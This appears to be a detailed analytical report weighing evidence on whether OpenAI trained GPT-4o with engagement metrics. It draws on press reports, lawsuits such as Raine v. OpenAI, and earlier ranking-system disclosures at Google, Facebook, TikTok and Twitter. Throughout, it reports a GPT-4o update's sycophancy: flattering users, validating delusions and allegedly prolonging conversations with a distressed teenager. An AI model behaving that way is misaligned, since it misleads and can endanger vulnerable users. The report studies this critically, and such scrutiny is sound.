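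Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in the October announcement, Turley told all employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer model wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. This is a business target, and we can't tell from it whether employees were to reach it through training, new features or advertising. It also came six months after HH. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) mentions another target, one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, which the company missed.

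Altman's "code red" memo of December 2025 comes closer to discussing training. The Journal quotes his call for "better use of user signals" and explains that such signals include one-click feedback used as training data. His example was a top place on LM Arena, which suggests that he meant ratings. But "user signals" could also cover return visits, and he was writing about future models.

Other reports describe the same memo differently. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Altman hadn't said exactly what fixes to prioritize. Vice notes that the Journal's reporters had seen the memo and quotes the newspaper's first summary of it, which listed personalization, speed, reliability and a wider range of questions. These accounts may be compatible, since "better use of user signals" doesn't specify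 an exact fix. Still, they show how much readers' understanding of an unpublished memo depends on which sentence a reporter selects.

### The claims and their grades

The table grades each claim by how well placed its source was to know it and whether anyone else supports it. "Strong" means OpenAI or a named executive stated it on the record. "Fair" means people in a position to know told a newspaper. "Weak" means someone inferred it. The grade applies only to the claim as worded, so a claim graded "Strong" can still leave the role uncertain.

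| Statement | Source and its access | Metric | Role | Grade | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The update added a reward based on thumbs ratings | OpenAI, with full access to its records | User rating | Training reward | Strong | The weight, and whether earlier updates had such a reward |
| Training gave too much weight to exchanges users liked | Hill and Valentino-DeVries, on the company's review of HH | User rating | Training reward | Fair, and OpenAI's posts agree | Which kinds of feedback "liked" covers |
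| GPT-4o learned from side-by-side choices (LUPO) | Schechner and colleagues, from people involved in training | User rating | Training reward | Fair | Which updates, and with what weight |
| A/B tests covered ratings, preferences and "usage patterns" | OpenAI | User rating and unnamed usage metrics | Measured in an A/B test | Strong | The metrics, and the rule for choosing |
| HH's users were more likely to return daily | Hill and Valentino-DeVries, from four employees | Return rate | Measured in an A/B test, probably used to select | Fair | The size of the lead, and whether it decided the choice |
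| OpenAI launched because test users responded well | OpenAI | Not specified | Launch decision | Strong | Whether there was a threshold |
| OpenAI pays attention to whether people return | OpenAI | Return rate | None stated | Strong | What the company does with the number |
| GPT-4o increased daily users | Schechner and colleagues and To Vima, from insiders | Daily active users | None, since this is an outcome | Fair | How OpenAI excluded other causes |
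| Daily users should grow 5% by the end of 2025 | Hill and Valentino-DeVries, from four employees with Slack access | Daily active users | Business target | Fair | How employees were to achieve it |
| The flattery came from optimizing for engagement | Fortune, by inference | Not specified | Not specified | Weak | Nearly everything |

### How retellings merged the roles

Few people read the original posts and reports in full. Shorter retellings tend to combine the different metrics and roles into a single story about engagement.

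The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarizes the Times investigation. The Times wrote of HH that users "preferred its responses and were more likely to come back". The Decoder writes that HH won "because users returned more frequently", which omits the preference and presents a result of the test as the reason for the choice. The Times called the return rate "an important measuring stick", while The Decoder calls it one of "the key success metrics". The Decoder also reports that OpenAI "optimized the chatbot specifically to boost interaction rates", which most readers would take to mean training.

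The Times wrote that OpenAI "turned a dial" that made usage go up. According to its own reporting, the dial was the weight on exchanges that users liked, and usage grew as a result, but a reader could easily take the phrase to mean that OpenAI trained the model for engagement. Six months earlier, The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*, which drew on OpenAI's technical post, had accurately attributed the flattery to clashing reward signals and thumbs feedback.

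Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarized the same Times investigation in one sentence, in which the tone team was "overruled when A/B testing showed users kept coming back". The Times had written only that "performance metrics" took priority, and these metrics included preferences.

In the code red memo, Altman asked for "better use of user signals". Tangermann, in the Futurism article *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, described this as "doubling down on user feedback to boost engagement". His guess about the motive may well be right, since the company was losing ground to Google and had just set a growth target. But anyone who cites the article as a report of the memo will attribute to Altman an aim that isn't in the words quoted from it.

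Press accounts can also distort a denial. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting* presents the August post as an admission, because "no longer" implies that the company used to do this, which the post does not say. The article also quotes OpenAI as writing "We're not trying to maximize the time you spend with ChatGPT". That sentence is not in the post, though OpenAI may have removed it later.

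Jang wrote on Reddit that "we didn't bake in enough nuance", but two accounts disagree about what the remark referred to. Georgetown Law applies it to the way OpenAI incorporated user feedback, while VentureBeat connects it with earlier efforts to reduce false statements, which had made models hedge too much. Readers would need to check the original thread to tell which is right.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who spent two years at OpenAI working on how it built and priced its models, resigned in February 2026 and explained why in a New York Times essay that DT Next republished. She wrote that "it has been reported that the company already optimises for daily active users", and that it "likely" does so by making the model more flattering. The first claim relies on press reports, which had described daily users as a number on dashboards and as a company target, and the second is a guess. Her essay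 is first-hand evidence of why she left and of her worries about advertising, but it adds no new evidence about training. An article that cites "a former OpenAI researcher" for the claim that OpenAI optimises for daily users would be repeating those press reports while appearing to cite an insider.

### How far to trust each kind of source

The strength of the evidence for HH's higher return rate depends on whether the four employees who reported it learned of it independently. Suppose an employee is three times as likely to report the higher rate if it is true as if it is false. Four independent reports would have a combined likelihood ratio of 3⁴ = 81, which would raise a reader's confidence from 50% to about 99%. If all four employees had read the same Slack message, the ratio would be only about 3, and confidence would rise only to 75%. The Times doesn't explain how the four knew the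 test result. Its evidence for the 5% target is better in this respect, because the employees had access to the Slack where Turley had posted his announcement.

Anonymity makes the press accounts harder to check, since outsiders can't ask the sources what they saw or whether they had a grievance. The Times's anonymous sources feared losing their jobs, which is a good reason for secrecy. The newspapers also have their own interests. The Journal discloses that its owner, News Corp, has a licensing deal with OpenAI. Still, anonymous employees are the only public source for many of the useful details, including the names HH and LUPO. Such names are hard to guess, and an investigator with access to the company's records can search for them.

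The newspapers and OpenAI agree most about user feedback. Both newspapers interviewed people inside the company and concluded that training had relied too heavily on what users liked. These sources had probably read OpenAI's May post, so they may have repeated its explanation. But the people who described LUPO added a method that isn't in the post, which makes simple repetition less likely.

OpenAI could check its own accounts against its records, but it also chose what to leave out. Its statements are most useful when they are specific and embarrassing, like the admission about thumbs ratings. Their omissions are much weaker evidence. For example, OpenAI's list of factors in its reward signals ends with "and so on", so leaving out return visits isn't a denial that they were used. Georgetown Law notes that the company has published only high-level summaries and has not had them independently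 verified.

An unpublished memo is good evidence of what a manager wanted on a certain date if a reporter quotes it rather than just characterizing it, but it is weaker evidence of what engineers then did. Turley's 5% goal and Altman's call for better user signals are both instructions for future work, and neither report links them to a particular reward or launch.

### What the record supports in each role

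These are the verdicts for the grid. They concern the April 2025 update unless the cell gives another date.

| Metric | Training reward | A/B selection | Release gate | Business target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session length or time spent | Not reported | Unknown, though "usage patterns" could include it | Not reported | OpenAI denied using it as its measure of success in August 2025 |
| Return rate | Not reported | Probable, alongside preferences | Possible, but no threshold reported | Probable |
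| Daily active users | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Well supported for October 2025, unknown for April |
| User rating (not an engagement metric) | Established for thumbs ratings, probable for side-by-side choices | Very probable | Possible, but no threshold reported | A high rank on LM Arena, in December 2025 |

Neither OpenAI's posts nor the Times and Journal reports state that return rate, session length or daily active users served as a training reward for this update or any other. Retellings that seem to say so add no new source. The record does not rule out such a reward either, because OpenAI has never published the full list of its reward signals.

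OpenAI trained the April 2025 GPT-4o update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It launched the update after a test in which, according to four employees, people preferred the new version's answers and came back more often.

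## What court filings prove and what they only allege

Journalists depend on what insiders are willing to tell them. A plaintiff, the person or state that sues, can use discovery to make the company hand over relevant documents, and its engineers may have to answer questions under oath. A lawsuit could therefore settle how OpenAI used engagement metrics. But a US lawsuit produces many kinds of documents over several years, and the earliest, which usually get the most press coverage, contain the least evidence about training.

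### What a complaint is worth

A lawsuit starts with a complaint, which sets out what the plaintiff hopes to prove. No judge has checked it. The lawyer who signs it vouches only that its factual claims have some support, or will probably have it after discovery. The law also largely protects complaints from defamation suits, so lawyers can include allegations that a newspaper might not risk printing.

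When plaintiffs have no first-hand knowledge of something, they allege it "upon information and belief". The phrase covers everything from a well-founded conclusion to a guess, and it often appears just once, near the beginning of a complaint, and applies to most of what follows. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. In the amended complaint, Edelson PC's *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*, they claim personal knowledge only of their own acts and experiences, and they allege everything about how OpenAI designed its models on information and belief.

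In *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026), filed in June, the Florida Attorney General claims personal knowledge of the defendants' public statements and pleads the rest on information and belief. A quotation from an OpenAI blog post in the complaint is as good evidence as the post itself, but the state's explanations of why OpenAI built a feature rest on information and belief, as the Raines' do.

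Some parts of a complaint are much better evidence than others. The Raines found Adam's chats on his devices, so the answers they quote are probably accurate, although their lawyers chose which ones to include. The lawyers also write that OpenAI's systems "tracked" Adam's use, which averaged 3.7 hours a day by March 2025. Anyone with Adam's chats could estimate that figure from the timestamps, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI measures time spent.

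### The engagement claims in Raine v. OpenAI

In a passage that cites no source, the lawyers at Edelson PC allege that OpenAI gave GPT-4o features intended to "maximize session duration". The phrase names a metric but describes a design goal, which product managers could have had without anyone putting session length into a reward or an A/B test.

The lawyers then infer the goal from the chatbot's behaviour. They write in the complaint that GPT-4o "consistently selected responses that prolonged interaction", and give examples such as "I'm here if you want to talk more". They add that Adam and the chatbot eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day. But a teenager in growing distress might write more and more to any chatbot that answered him, and an offer to keep talking can have several causes.

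The complaint itself documents one of those causes. In May 2024, OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, under which the chatbot should give users with mental health problems space to feel heard and should not "change or quit the conversation". A model that followed this rule would make such offers even if nobody at OpenAI had measured a session.

The Raines' lawyers treat the rule as proof of an engagement motive. In their introduction, they quote a few words of it and conclude that "Engagement became the primary directive." The full passage, which they quote much later, also instructs the model to encourage people to seek support and give them crisis resources. The lawyers contrast the rule with OpenAI's 2022 guidelines, which they describe as a ban on any discussion of suicide. But the guidelines, as quoted, cover content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm",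 which might not include a user's statement that he feels suicidal.

OpenAI's rules did change, and anyone can compare the published versions. The motive is harder to establish. A company might want its chatbot to keep talking with a suicidal user because long sessions are good for business, or because it thinks an abrupt refusal could harm the user. The rule may also have affected training, since OpenAI lists agreement with the Model Spec among its reward signals. But that signal would reward the model for following the rule, which wouldn't require an engagement metric.

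The parents had already accused OpenAI in August 2025 of design choices that put engagement ahead of safety, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. According to TIME (2025), the amended version in October changed the legal theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages, and the family's lawyer Jay Edelson spoke of an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement". The lawyers' argument that there was such a decision rests mainly on the public rules, not on internal documents about it.

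The lawyers also quote OpenAI's admission that it "did not fully account for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time". They left out the first half of the sentence, where OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback, which points to user ratings. The admission is also about the update that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025, two weeks after Adam's death, not the versions he had used since September 2024. It may still be relevant, because Altman said that more than one update had been too flattering.

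The complaint's main passages about engagement have no footnotes. Its first footnote supports a different claim, that OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, and cites the transcript of a June 2025 hearing in the copyright litigation against OpenAI.

### Many complaints with the same wording

In February 2026, a judge combined the Raine case with eleven others in an order titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (San Francisco Superior Court, 2026), also known as JCCP 5431. OpenAI supported combining the cases, and the Raines opposed it. Lawyers at other organizations, including the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, wrote a memorandum in favour, covering the first eight cases. They allege "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions" and "algorithmic insistence on multi-turn engagement". Both phrases appear word for word in the Raine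 complaint.

Some of the same lawyers represent the plaintiffs in Tech Justice Law Project's *Jacob Lee Irwin v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) and *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). Each plaintiff gives a separate account of what the chatbot wrote. But the number of complaints adds little evidence about how OpenAI trained the model, because lawyers can properly reuse text from one complaint in another.

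Counting similar complaints as independent evidence overstates their weight. Suppose that lawyers would allege engagement optimization with a probability of 0.95 if OpenAI had rewarded engagement, and 0.9 if it hadn't, since they can't see the reward either way. One complaint then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, which raises the probability that OpenAI rewarded engagement from 50% to 51%. Someone who wrongly treated eight complaints as independent would arrive at 61%.

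The state lawsuits have the same problem. Eight states sued on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states filed separately but share counsel, and that their complaints contain large identical passages. Texas sued later that month.

The table lists the main engagement allegations.

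| Who alleges it | Allegation | Metric | Role alleged | Basis given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Raines | OpenAI designed features to "maximize session duration" | Session length | Design goal | None |
| The Raines | The model chose answers that "prolonged interaction" | Conversation length | Not stated | Adam's chats |
| The Raines | OpenAI changed the Model Spec to "maximize user engagement" | Not specified | Motive for a rule | The public rules |
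| Florida | Sycophancy was meant to draw users into "deeper and deeper conversations" | Conversation length | Design goal | A newspaper's analysis of chats |
| Florida | OpenAI designed ChatGPT "to keep users hooked into conversations by any means" | Not specified | Design goal | None |
| Arizona | OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to "maximize compulsive use among minors" | Compulsive use, undefined | Design goal | Not given in the press release as quoted |

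The Arizona allegation comes closest to a claim about training. RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026) quotes the attorney general's press release, which refers to a "trained tendency toward agreement", but training on thumbs ratings could also have produced that tendency. The Texas allegation is broader still. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* summarizes it as a claim that the chatbot is addictive to children, which describes an effect on users and would fit any role.

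The Florida Attorney General's complaint alleges that engagement helps training, because long conversations supply OpenAI with more training data, rather than that training promotes engagement. Its description of how ChatGPT learned to answer mentions supervised learning and reinforcement learning from human trainers. The complaint presents sycophancy as a feature that OpenAI introduced in 2025, whereas the Raines allege that GPT-4o had it at its launch in May 2024.

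Lawyers have good reasons to be vague. They haven't seen the reward formula, and a broad allegation entitles them to request more kinds of documents than a narrow one. They also may not need to prove what role the reward signal played. In California, a plaintiff can win a design-defect claim by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, whatever the maker's reasons. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, which the states could prove without mentioning a reward signal.

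### How complaints and news reports cite each other

The footnote nearest to Florida's claim about "deeper and deeper conversations" leads to a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations, which found that the chatbot told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". The analysis counted answers. It contains no evidence about why OpenAI's model agreed so often, and the claim about intent comes from Florida's lawyers.

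News coverage then reported the allegation as fact. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* repeats the Post's figure from the complaint and states that sycophancy "was a designed feature of GPT-4o", without attributing this claim to Florida. A lawyer drafting the next complaint could cite that sentence as press reporting.

Complaints also cite other complaints. Florida's account of Adam Raine's death cites the Raines' original complaint in four footnotes. Its passage alleging that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's safety testing is almost identical to one in the Raines' amended complaint. The Raines cite unnamed "reports" for the claim that testing was shortened, and Florida cites a Futurism article for an employee's remark that the company "basically failed at the process". The eight states' complaints also refer to the families' wrongful-death cases, according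 to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026).

The Raine complaint, the Florida complaint, a report on the eight states and the PPC Land article do not show that a family, nine states and a news outlet each found evidence of engagement training. A reader can trace each claim to a chat log, a company document or a person who was there, and count each of these sources only once. Claims about OpenAI's use of engagement metrics in training usually come from OpenAI's own posts or reporting by the Times and the Journal, or have no identifiable source.

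### What a ruling on the complaint and an answer add

Before discovery gets far, the defendant can ask the judge to dismiss the case. California's state courts call this request a demurrer. The judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether the defendant would have broken the law. If the case survives, the ruling may well contain a sentence such as "OpenAI designed GPT-4o to maximize session length," but the judge would only be repeating the complaint. A headline such as "Judge agrees that ChatGPT was built to be addictive" would be wrong.

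The coordinated California cases had not yet reached this point together when the judge combined them. The San Francisco Superior Court paused them until a single judge was assigned to the whole group. In the meantime, it barred further challenges to the complaints and discovery motions, such as a request to force OpenAI to hand over a document, though lawyers still had to discuss discovery disputes that were already open. The order designates the cases "complex", which is an administrative category unrelated to whether the claims are true.

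The defendant also files an answer. In federal court, it must respond to each allegation, and any allegation it doesn't deny counts as admitted, so a specific admission about a reward would be very strong evidence. In California's state courts, a defendant can usually deny everything in a single sentence. Such a denial provides almost no evidence, because a company would file it whether or not it had rewarded engagement. OpenAI answered the Raines' lawsuit in November 2025, denying that it had caused Adam's death and blaming his misuse of ChatGPT. That defence doesn't help establish how OpenAI trained the model.

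### What discovery brought out in the copyright case

The copyright litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft has gone much further. The New York Times and other publishers allege that the companies copied their articles to train AI models, and the companies reply that this was fair use, which the law permits. By September 2026, both sides had asked for summary judgment, a ruling that a court can make without a trial if no important fact is in dispute. Each side has to support its request with evidence, so internal documents and sworn testimony begin to appear in public.

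These filings contain details that outsiders could hardly have guessed. The Indian Express reports that Microsoft supplied OpenAI with data from its Bing search engine between 2019 and 2022 under the codename Project Taxi. A later effort, Project Mango, produced a dataset with copies of at least 160,903 of the publishers' works. Discovery is a good way to obtain project names, dates and counts like these. If OpenAI trained a model to predict return visits, that project probably had a name and left similar records.

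A quotable document can be weak evidence of what a company decided. In a January 2023 memo, Brent Hecht, a director of applied science at Microsoft, called large-scale copying for AI training an "astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions". Microsoft replied that he was speaking for himself and that the company employed him "to present divergent and asymmetric perspectives", not to make decisions. Microsoft is a defendant describing an awkward witness, so its account needs checking too, but it has a point. The memo is good evidence that someone inside the company objected, and perhaps that managers had heard the objection. It doesn't establish what the company decided, and it is for the court to rule on whether the copying was legal.

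If an OpenAI engineer wrote, "We're training this thing to get people hooked," newspapers would quote it, but it would be weaker evidence of a training reward than a spreadsheet of reward weights. To use the message as evidence, a reader would need to know whether the engineer worked on the reward, which model the message was about, and whether "training" meant reinforcement learning or the whole process of making the product.

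Lawyers also choose which sentences to quote. Search Engine Journal describes the publishers' brief of 17 September 2026, which quotes an OpenAI engineer as writing, "no matter how prominently we show the links, users won't click." It also quotes Nick Turley, who set the later target for daily users, as saying that there was "no good reason to click" once ChatGPT had answered. The brief is one side's argument, and the court had not ruled when it appeared. The surrounding messages might change the meaning of either remark. The Times, which reported that the engineer wrote in February 2023, is a plaintiff in the suit against OpenAI. That conflict of interest is also relevant to its investigation into HH.

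Numbers from discovery can mislead in the same way. According to the brief, people clicked on links to the Times's websites 87% to 93% less often in Bing Chat than in ordinary Bing search. Search Engine Journal points out that the passage doesn't give the date of the data, the number of searches, the selection method or the meaning of the two ends of the range. An exhibit stating that HH "raised return visits by 2%" would leave the same questions open, along with whether anyone used the number to choose the model.

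A deposition, in which lawyers question a witness under oath before trial, can fill such gaps, but its value depends on what the witness saw. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that chatbot answers could replace visits to websites. He also said that if he had known OpenAI was training on paywalled material, he would have used Microsoft's right to make OpenAI retrain its models. Taking an oath doesn't make that second statement, a prediction, more reliable. An engineer who set the reward weights would be a better witness than a chief executive on whether a chatbot was trained to increase engagement.

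Discovery can also produce a lot of material that doesn't bear on training rewards. In November 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The conversations date from December 2022 to November 2024, so they can't show how the April 2025 update behaved. Even with a later sample, experts could measure habits such as flattery but couldn't identify their causes.

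The publishers also accused OpenAI of deleting chat logs that could have been evidence. OpenAI rejected the accusation and said it deleted chats to protect users' privacy. In May 2025, the court ordered it to keep logs that it would otherwise have deleted. Such an order preserves possible evidence and is not a finding that a company destroyed any on purpose. If a court did find that, it could let the jury assume the missing material was unfavourable, but the jury would still not know what was in it.

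### Why the public may never see the documents

Most documents from discovery stay private because the two sides exchange them directly. A protective order usually lets each side mark documents as confidential and forbids the other to use them outside the case. The Raines' lawyers could have a complete list of OpenAI's reward signals and be unable to tell anyone. So neither their silence about OpenAI's records nor their confidence in interviews is evidence of what the records contain.

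State investigators can demand documents even before they sue. In June 2026, 42 states sent OpenAI a subpoena. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026) reports that the subpoena concerns features such as "engagement hooks" and the chatbot's agreeable tone, and notes that a subpoena is not a verdict. The subpoena shows what the states want to know, but the documents they receive may remain confidential.

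Once a lawyer attaches a document to a request for summary judgment or uses it at trial, the public generally has a right to see it, though a judge can still seal it or let the company black out parts. OpenAI could argue that its reward weights are trade secrets, and a judge might well agree. The public version of an exhibit might then show a signal called "retention" with its weight blacked out.

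### Verdicts and settlements

At trial, each side can question the other's witnesses and challenge its documents, so a finding on a specific question deserves considerable weight. Still, the usual standard in civil cases is only that something is more likely than not. Juries also tend to answer broad questions. If a jury decided that ChatGPT's design was defective and had contributed to a death, it might have believed that OpenAI rewarded session length, or it might have thought only that the chatbot should have ended the conversation. The testimony and exhibits would then be more informative about training than the verdict. A judge who decides a case without a jury normally has to explain the findings, so it is easier to see whether they cover the role of a metric such as session length.

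Many cases settle before trial. A settlement usually contains no admission, and companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of a trial and the wish to keep documents private. A large payment is therefore weak evidence that a company rewarded engagement in training. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the states also want court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. If OpenAI agreed in a settlement never to reward session length, the agreement would not show whether it had ever done so.

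A settlement can also stop evidence from being gathered or made public. Lawyers stop taking depositions, nobody files the remaining exhibits, and protective orders often require each side to return or destroy the other's confidential material. In January 2026, the chatbot company Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several lawsuits by families, including one over the death of a 14-year-old boy in Florida, without disclosing the terms. Whatever the families' lawyers had learned about how Character.AI trained its chatbots may never become public.

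## How documents settled the same question for search engines and social feeds

Search engines and social media feeds were the subject of a similar dispute before chatbots were. Outsiders knew that the companies recorded clicks, comments and viewing time, but argued for years about how the companies used this data. A click could be a ranking input, which counts towards the score that orders results or posts, or a test metric, which engineers only look at when they compare two versions of the product. In four cases, documents answered a good part of this question.

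### Google's clicks

Google repeatedly said publicly that clicks and similar behaviour, such as how long people stay on a page, did not affect its rankings, according to Near Media's *Google Ranking Leaks, Long-Tail Citations, AI Overview #Fails*. But in 2018, Gary Illyes of Google said that RankBrain, one of its ranking systems, used old search data to predict what a user would most likely click on. As late as September 2023, a careful observer could conclude that Google probably used clicks to judge its results and train its systems, but not as a ranking signal.

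The next month, Pandu Nayak, a vice president of search at Google, acknowledged under oath in the US government's antitrust case against the company that a system called Navboost was an important ranking signal. Blind Five Year Old's *What Pandu Nayak Taught Me About SEO*, a close reading of the transcript, counts 54 mentions of Navboost. The testimony seems to have attracted little attention in the search industry until that blog post appeared four weeks later. The post linked to the transcript, which led Search Engine Land to summarize the testimony in *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak*.

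In an exhibit published by the U.S. Department of Justice, notes of a call with Nayak define Navboost as a measure of how often users click on a particular document for a particular query over the most recent 13 months, broken down by location and device type. Google combines its signals into a single score that determines the order of the links, so clicks were a ranking input.

The exhibits also show that a metric's name can easily mislead people about what it measures. In another set of notes from the U.S. Department of Justice, Navboost appears next to a component called ABC, in which the C stands for clicks. But Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks* quotes the definition of C as how long a user historically stayed on a page before going back to the results.

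The word "trains" causes a similar problem. A court opinion quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* states that Google "trains Navboost on 13 months of user data". But Navboost isn't a machine learning system, as noted in the headline about the exhibits, so "trains" can't have the same meaning here as it does for a chatbot.

Neither exhibit, in its public form, reveals how much Navboost counts in the final score. The second is partly blacked out.

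In May 2024, internal documentation for a Google programming interface leaked. According to ProMarket, it covered more than 2,500 modules and more than 14,000 attributes, or data fields. ProMarket compares these attributes to the ingredients of a dish without the recipe. Hobo's *The Google Content Warehouse Leak 2024* reports that the fields included "goodClicks" and "lastLongestClicks". Google confirmed that the documentation was genuine but cautioned that parts might be outdated or incomplete.

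Without the trial, the leak would have settled very little. A field called "goodClicks" shows that Google had a place to store such a number, but Google would also need one if it used clicks only to evaluate tests. Because Nayak had already testified about Navboost, readers could treat the fields as probable details of a system they knew affected rankings. SparkToro (2024), whose co-founder Rand Fishkin first reported the leak, noted that some of the source's claims overlapped with what had come out in the antitrust case, which also made the source more believable.

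Some readers inferred more than the documents support. Near Media lists among Fishkin's observations that Navboost may be the single most powerful ranking factor. That may be true, but the documents can't establish it because they list fields without weights.

### Facebook's points

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would prioritise "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), which he presented as a way to strengthen personal connections. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported that Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, later emailed Facebook to complain about a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals did poorly. Peretti blamed the change to the feed. His guess was well informed, but he could base it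 only on the feed's behaviour, like a user who notices that a chatbot has begun to flatter.

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed documents in 2021 that contained the point system Facebook used to rank posts. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reported that from 2017 the ranking algorithm treated an emoji reaction as five times as valuable as a like. The documents therefore established that reactions were a ranking input, and gave their weight relative to likes from a known date.

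MSI also had more than one role, as a target for the News Feed team and as part of the formula that ranked posts. CNN Business' *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes internal charts that show comments, likes and reshares falling in late 2017, followed in December by a plan to refocus the feed on the new metric. According to an internal note quoted in KEYT's copy of the report, the team "decided to goal on meaningful interactions" and then had little over a month to choose the weights. It chose them using surveys of tens of thousands of users, the company's own data and a good deal of judgement. In a statement carried by Canal Meio, Facebook spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company had tested several versions before launch, so MSI may also have helped to select among them.

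The documents provide less evidence about motive. Falling engagement makes a commercial motive plausible, while Pusateri maintained that the aim was to improve people's experience, and both could be true.

The five-to-one ratio was also only a small part of the formula. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* mentions more than 10,000 variables and scores that could exceed a billion points, although the average post got a few hundred. It warns that the details come from past documents and may no longer apply. Pusateri described the formula as "continually updated", so the 2017 weight isn't reliable evidence of how Facebook ranks posts today.

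### TikTok's simplified equation

In December 2021, Ben Smith of the New York Times reported on an internal document called "TikTok Algo 101". People had long wondered how the app chose its videos, as Popular Science's *A look inside TikTok's seemingly all-knowing algorithm* recalls. Engineers in Beijing had written the document to explain the system to colleagues without technical training. According to a newsletter quoted by Carrigan (2021), in *The suprisingly familiar character of the TikTok algorithm*, it gives the company's "ultimate goal" as more daily active users, to be reached by raising the return rate and the time people spend in the app. It also contains an equation for scoring videos:

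P_like × V_like + P_comment × V_comment + E_playtime × V_playtime + P_play × V_play.

TikTok shows users the videos with the highest scores. The document separates the business target from the ranking inputs much more clearly than most public statements do. The target includes daily users and return visits, but the equation contains neither. Saying that "TikTok ranks videos by whether you'll come back tomorrow" would confuse the target with the inputs. The actual ranking system could still include a return-visit term, since the document calls the equation "highly simplified", according to Gizmodo Australia.

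The Times didn't define the symbols, and readers interpreted them differently. *What Makes TikTok Tick* takes P and E to be predictions about a particular user and V to be the value the company assigns to each action, so playtime is how many seconds the user will probably watch. Gizmodo Australia explains playtime as the length of the video. The newsletter Carrigan quotes describes scoring by the number of likes and comments, which would be a count of past actions. The first reading is the most natural, since an expected value is a probability times a value, but the equation alone doesn't confirm it.

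Even on that reading, nobody can use the equation to rank two videos without the V's. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking the first video and will watch it for 10 seconds, and has a 5% chance of liking the second but will watch it for 30. Ignoring comments and plays, the first video wins only if a like is worth more than about 133 seconds of viewing, because its 0.15 extra expected likes have to outweigh the second video's 20 extra seconds. The document therefore doesn't show whether TikTok cares mostly about watching time or likes. Julian McAuley, a computer scientist who reviewed it for the Times, found it short on detail about how TikTok makes its predictions and called the approach "traditional stuff", as quoted in FlowingData's *TikTok algorithms work because of a lot of data* (2021).

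### Twitter's weights

On 31 March 2023, under its new owner Elon Musk, Twitter (now X) published part of its code, including its engagement formula. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* calls this the first time a major social media platform had published such a formula. For each post, the software predicts the probability that the user will take each of several actions, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds up the results.

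Twitter's weights were in a readme file, a text file that accompanies code. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that a like was worth half a retweet, a reply 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author answered 75. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, by ernests, gives a reply a weight of 13.5 because Twitter had revised the file. By that weighting, a reply is worth 27 likes rather than 27 retweets.

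The released code still lacked the trained models and the data, and readers couldn't tell from the weights alone how much a change in score would alter a post's reach. The Knight Institute gives the example of the boost for paying subscribers, which might less than double their reach or more than quadruple it, depending on the user and the tweet. Only Twitter could know the actual effect, and only if it had run an A/B test.

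The code also contained a label called "author_is_republican". Robison (2023), in *Elon Musk's open-source Twitter code is 'completely dishonest' and akin to misinformation*, reported critics' complaint that the release omitted data needed to understand it, and this label is a good example. Twitter could have used it to favour Republicans or to check that the feed treated both parties alike, and the name doesn't show which. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* describes the earlier code as revealing "measurements favoring Republican over Democratic posts", but the label alone doesn't establish that.

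In January 2026, X released a new version in which the predictions come from a model based on Grok, its sister company's language model. This time X withheld the weights for "security reasons", Dataconomy reports. According to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, readers could therefore tell that a block counts against a post and a reply counts for it, but not how strongly. They had learned roughly as much from TikTok's document. The 2023 formula already used predicted probabilities, although a researcher quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* contrasts the new system with the 2023 one by saying that the older system counted real likes and shares.

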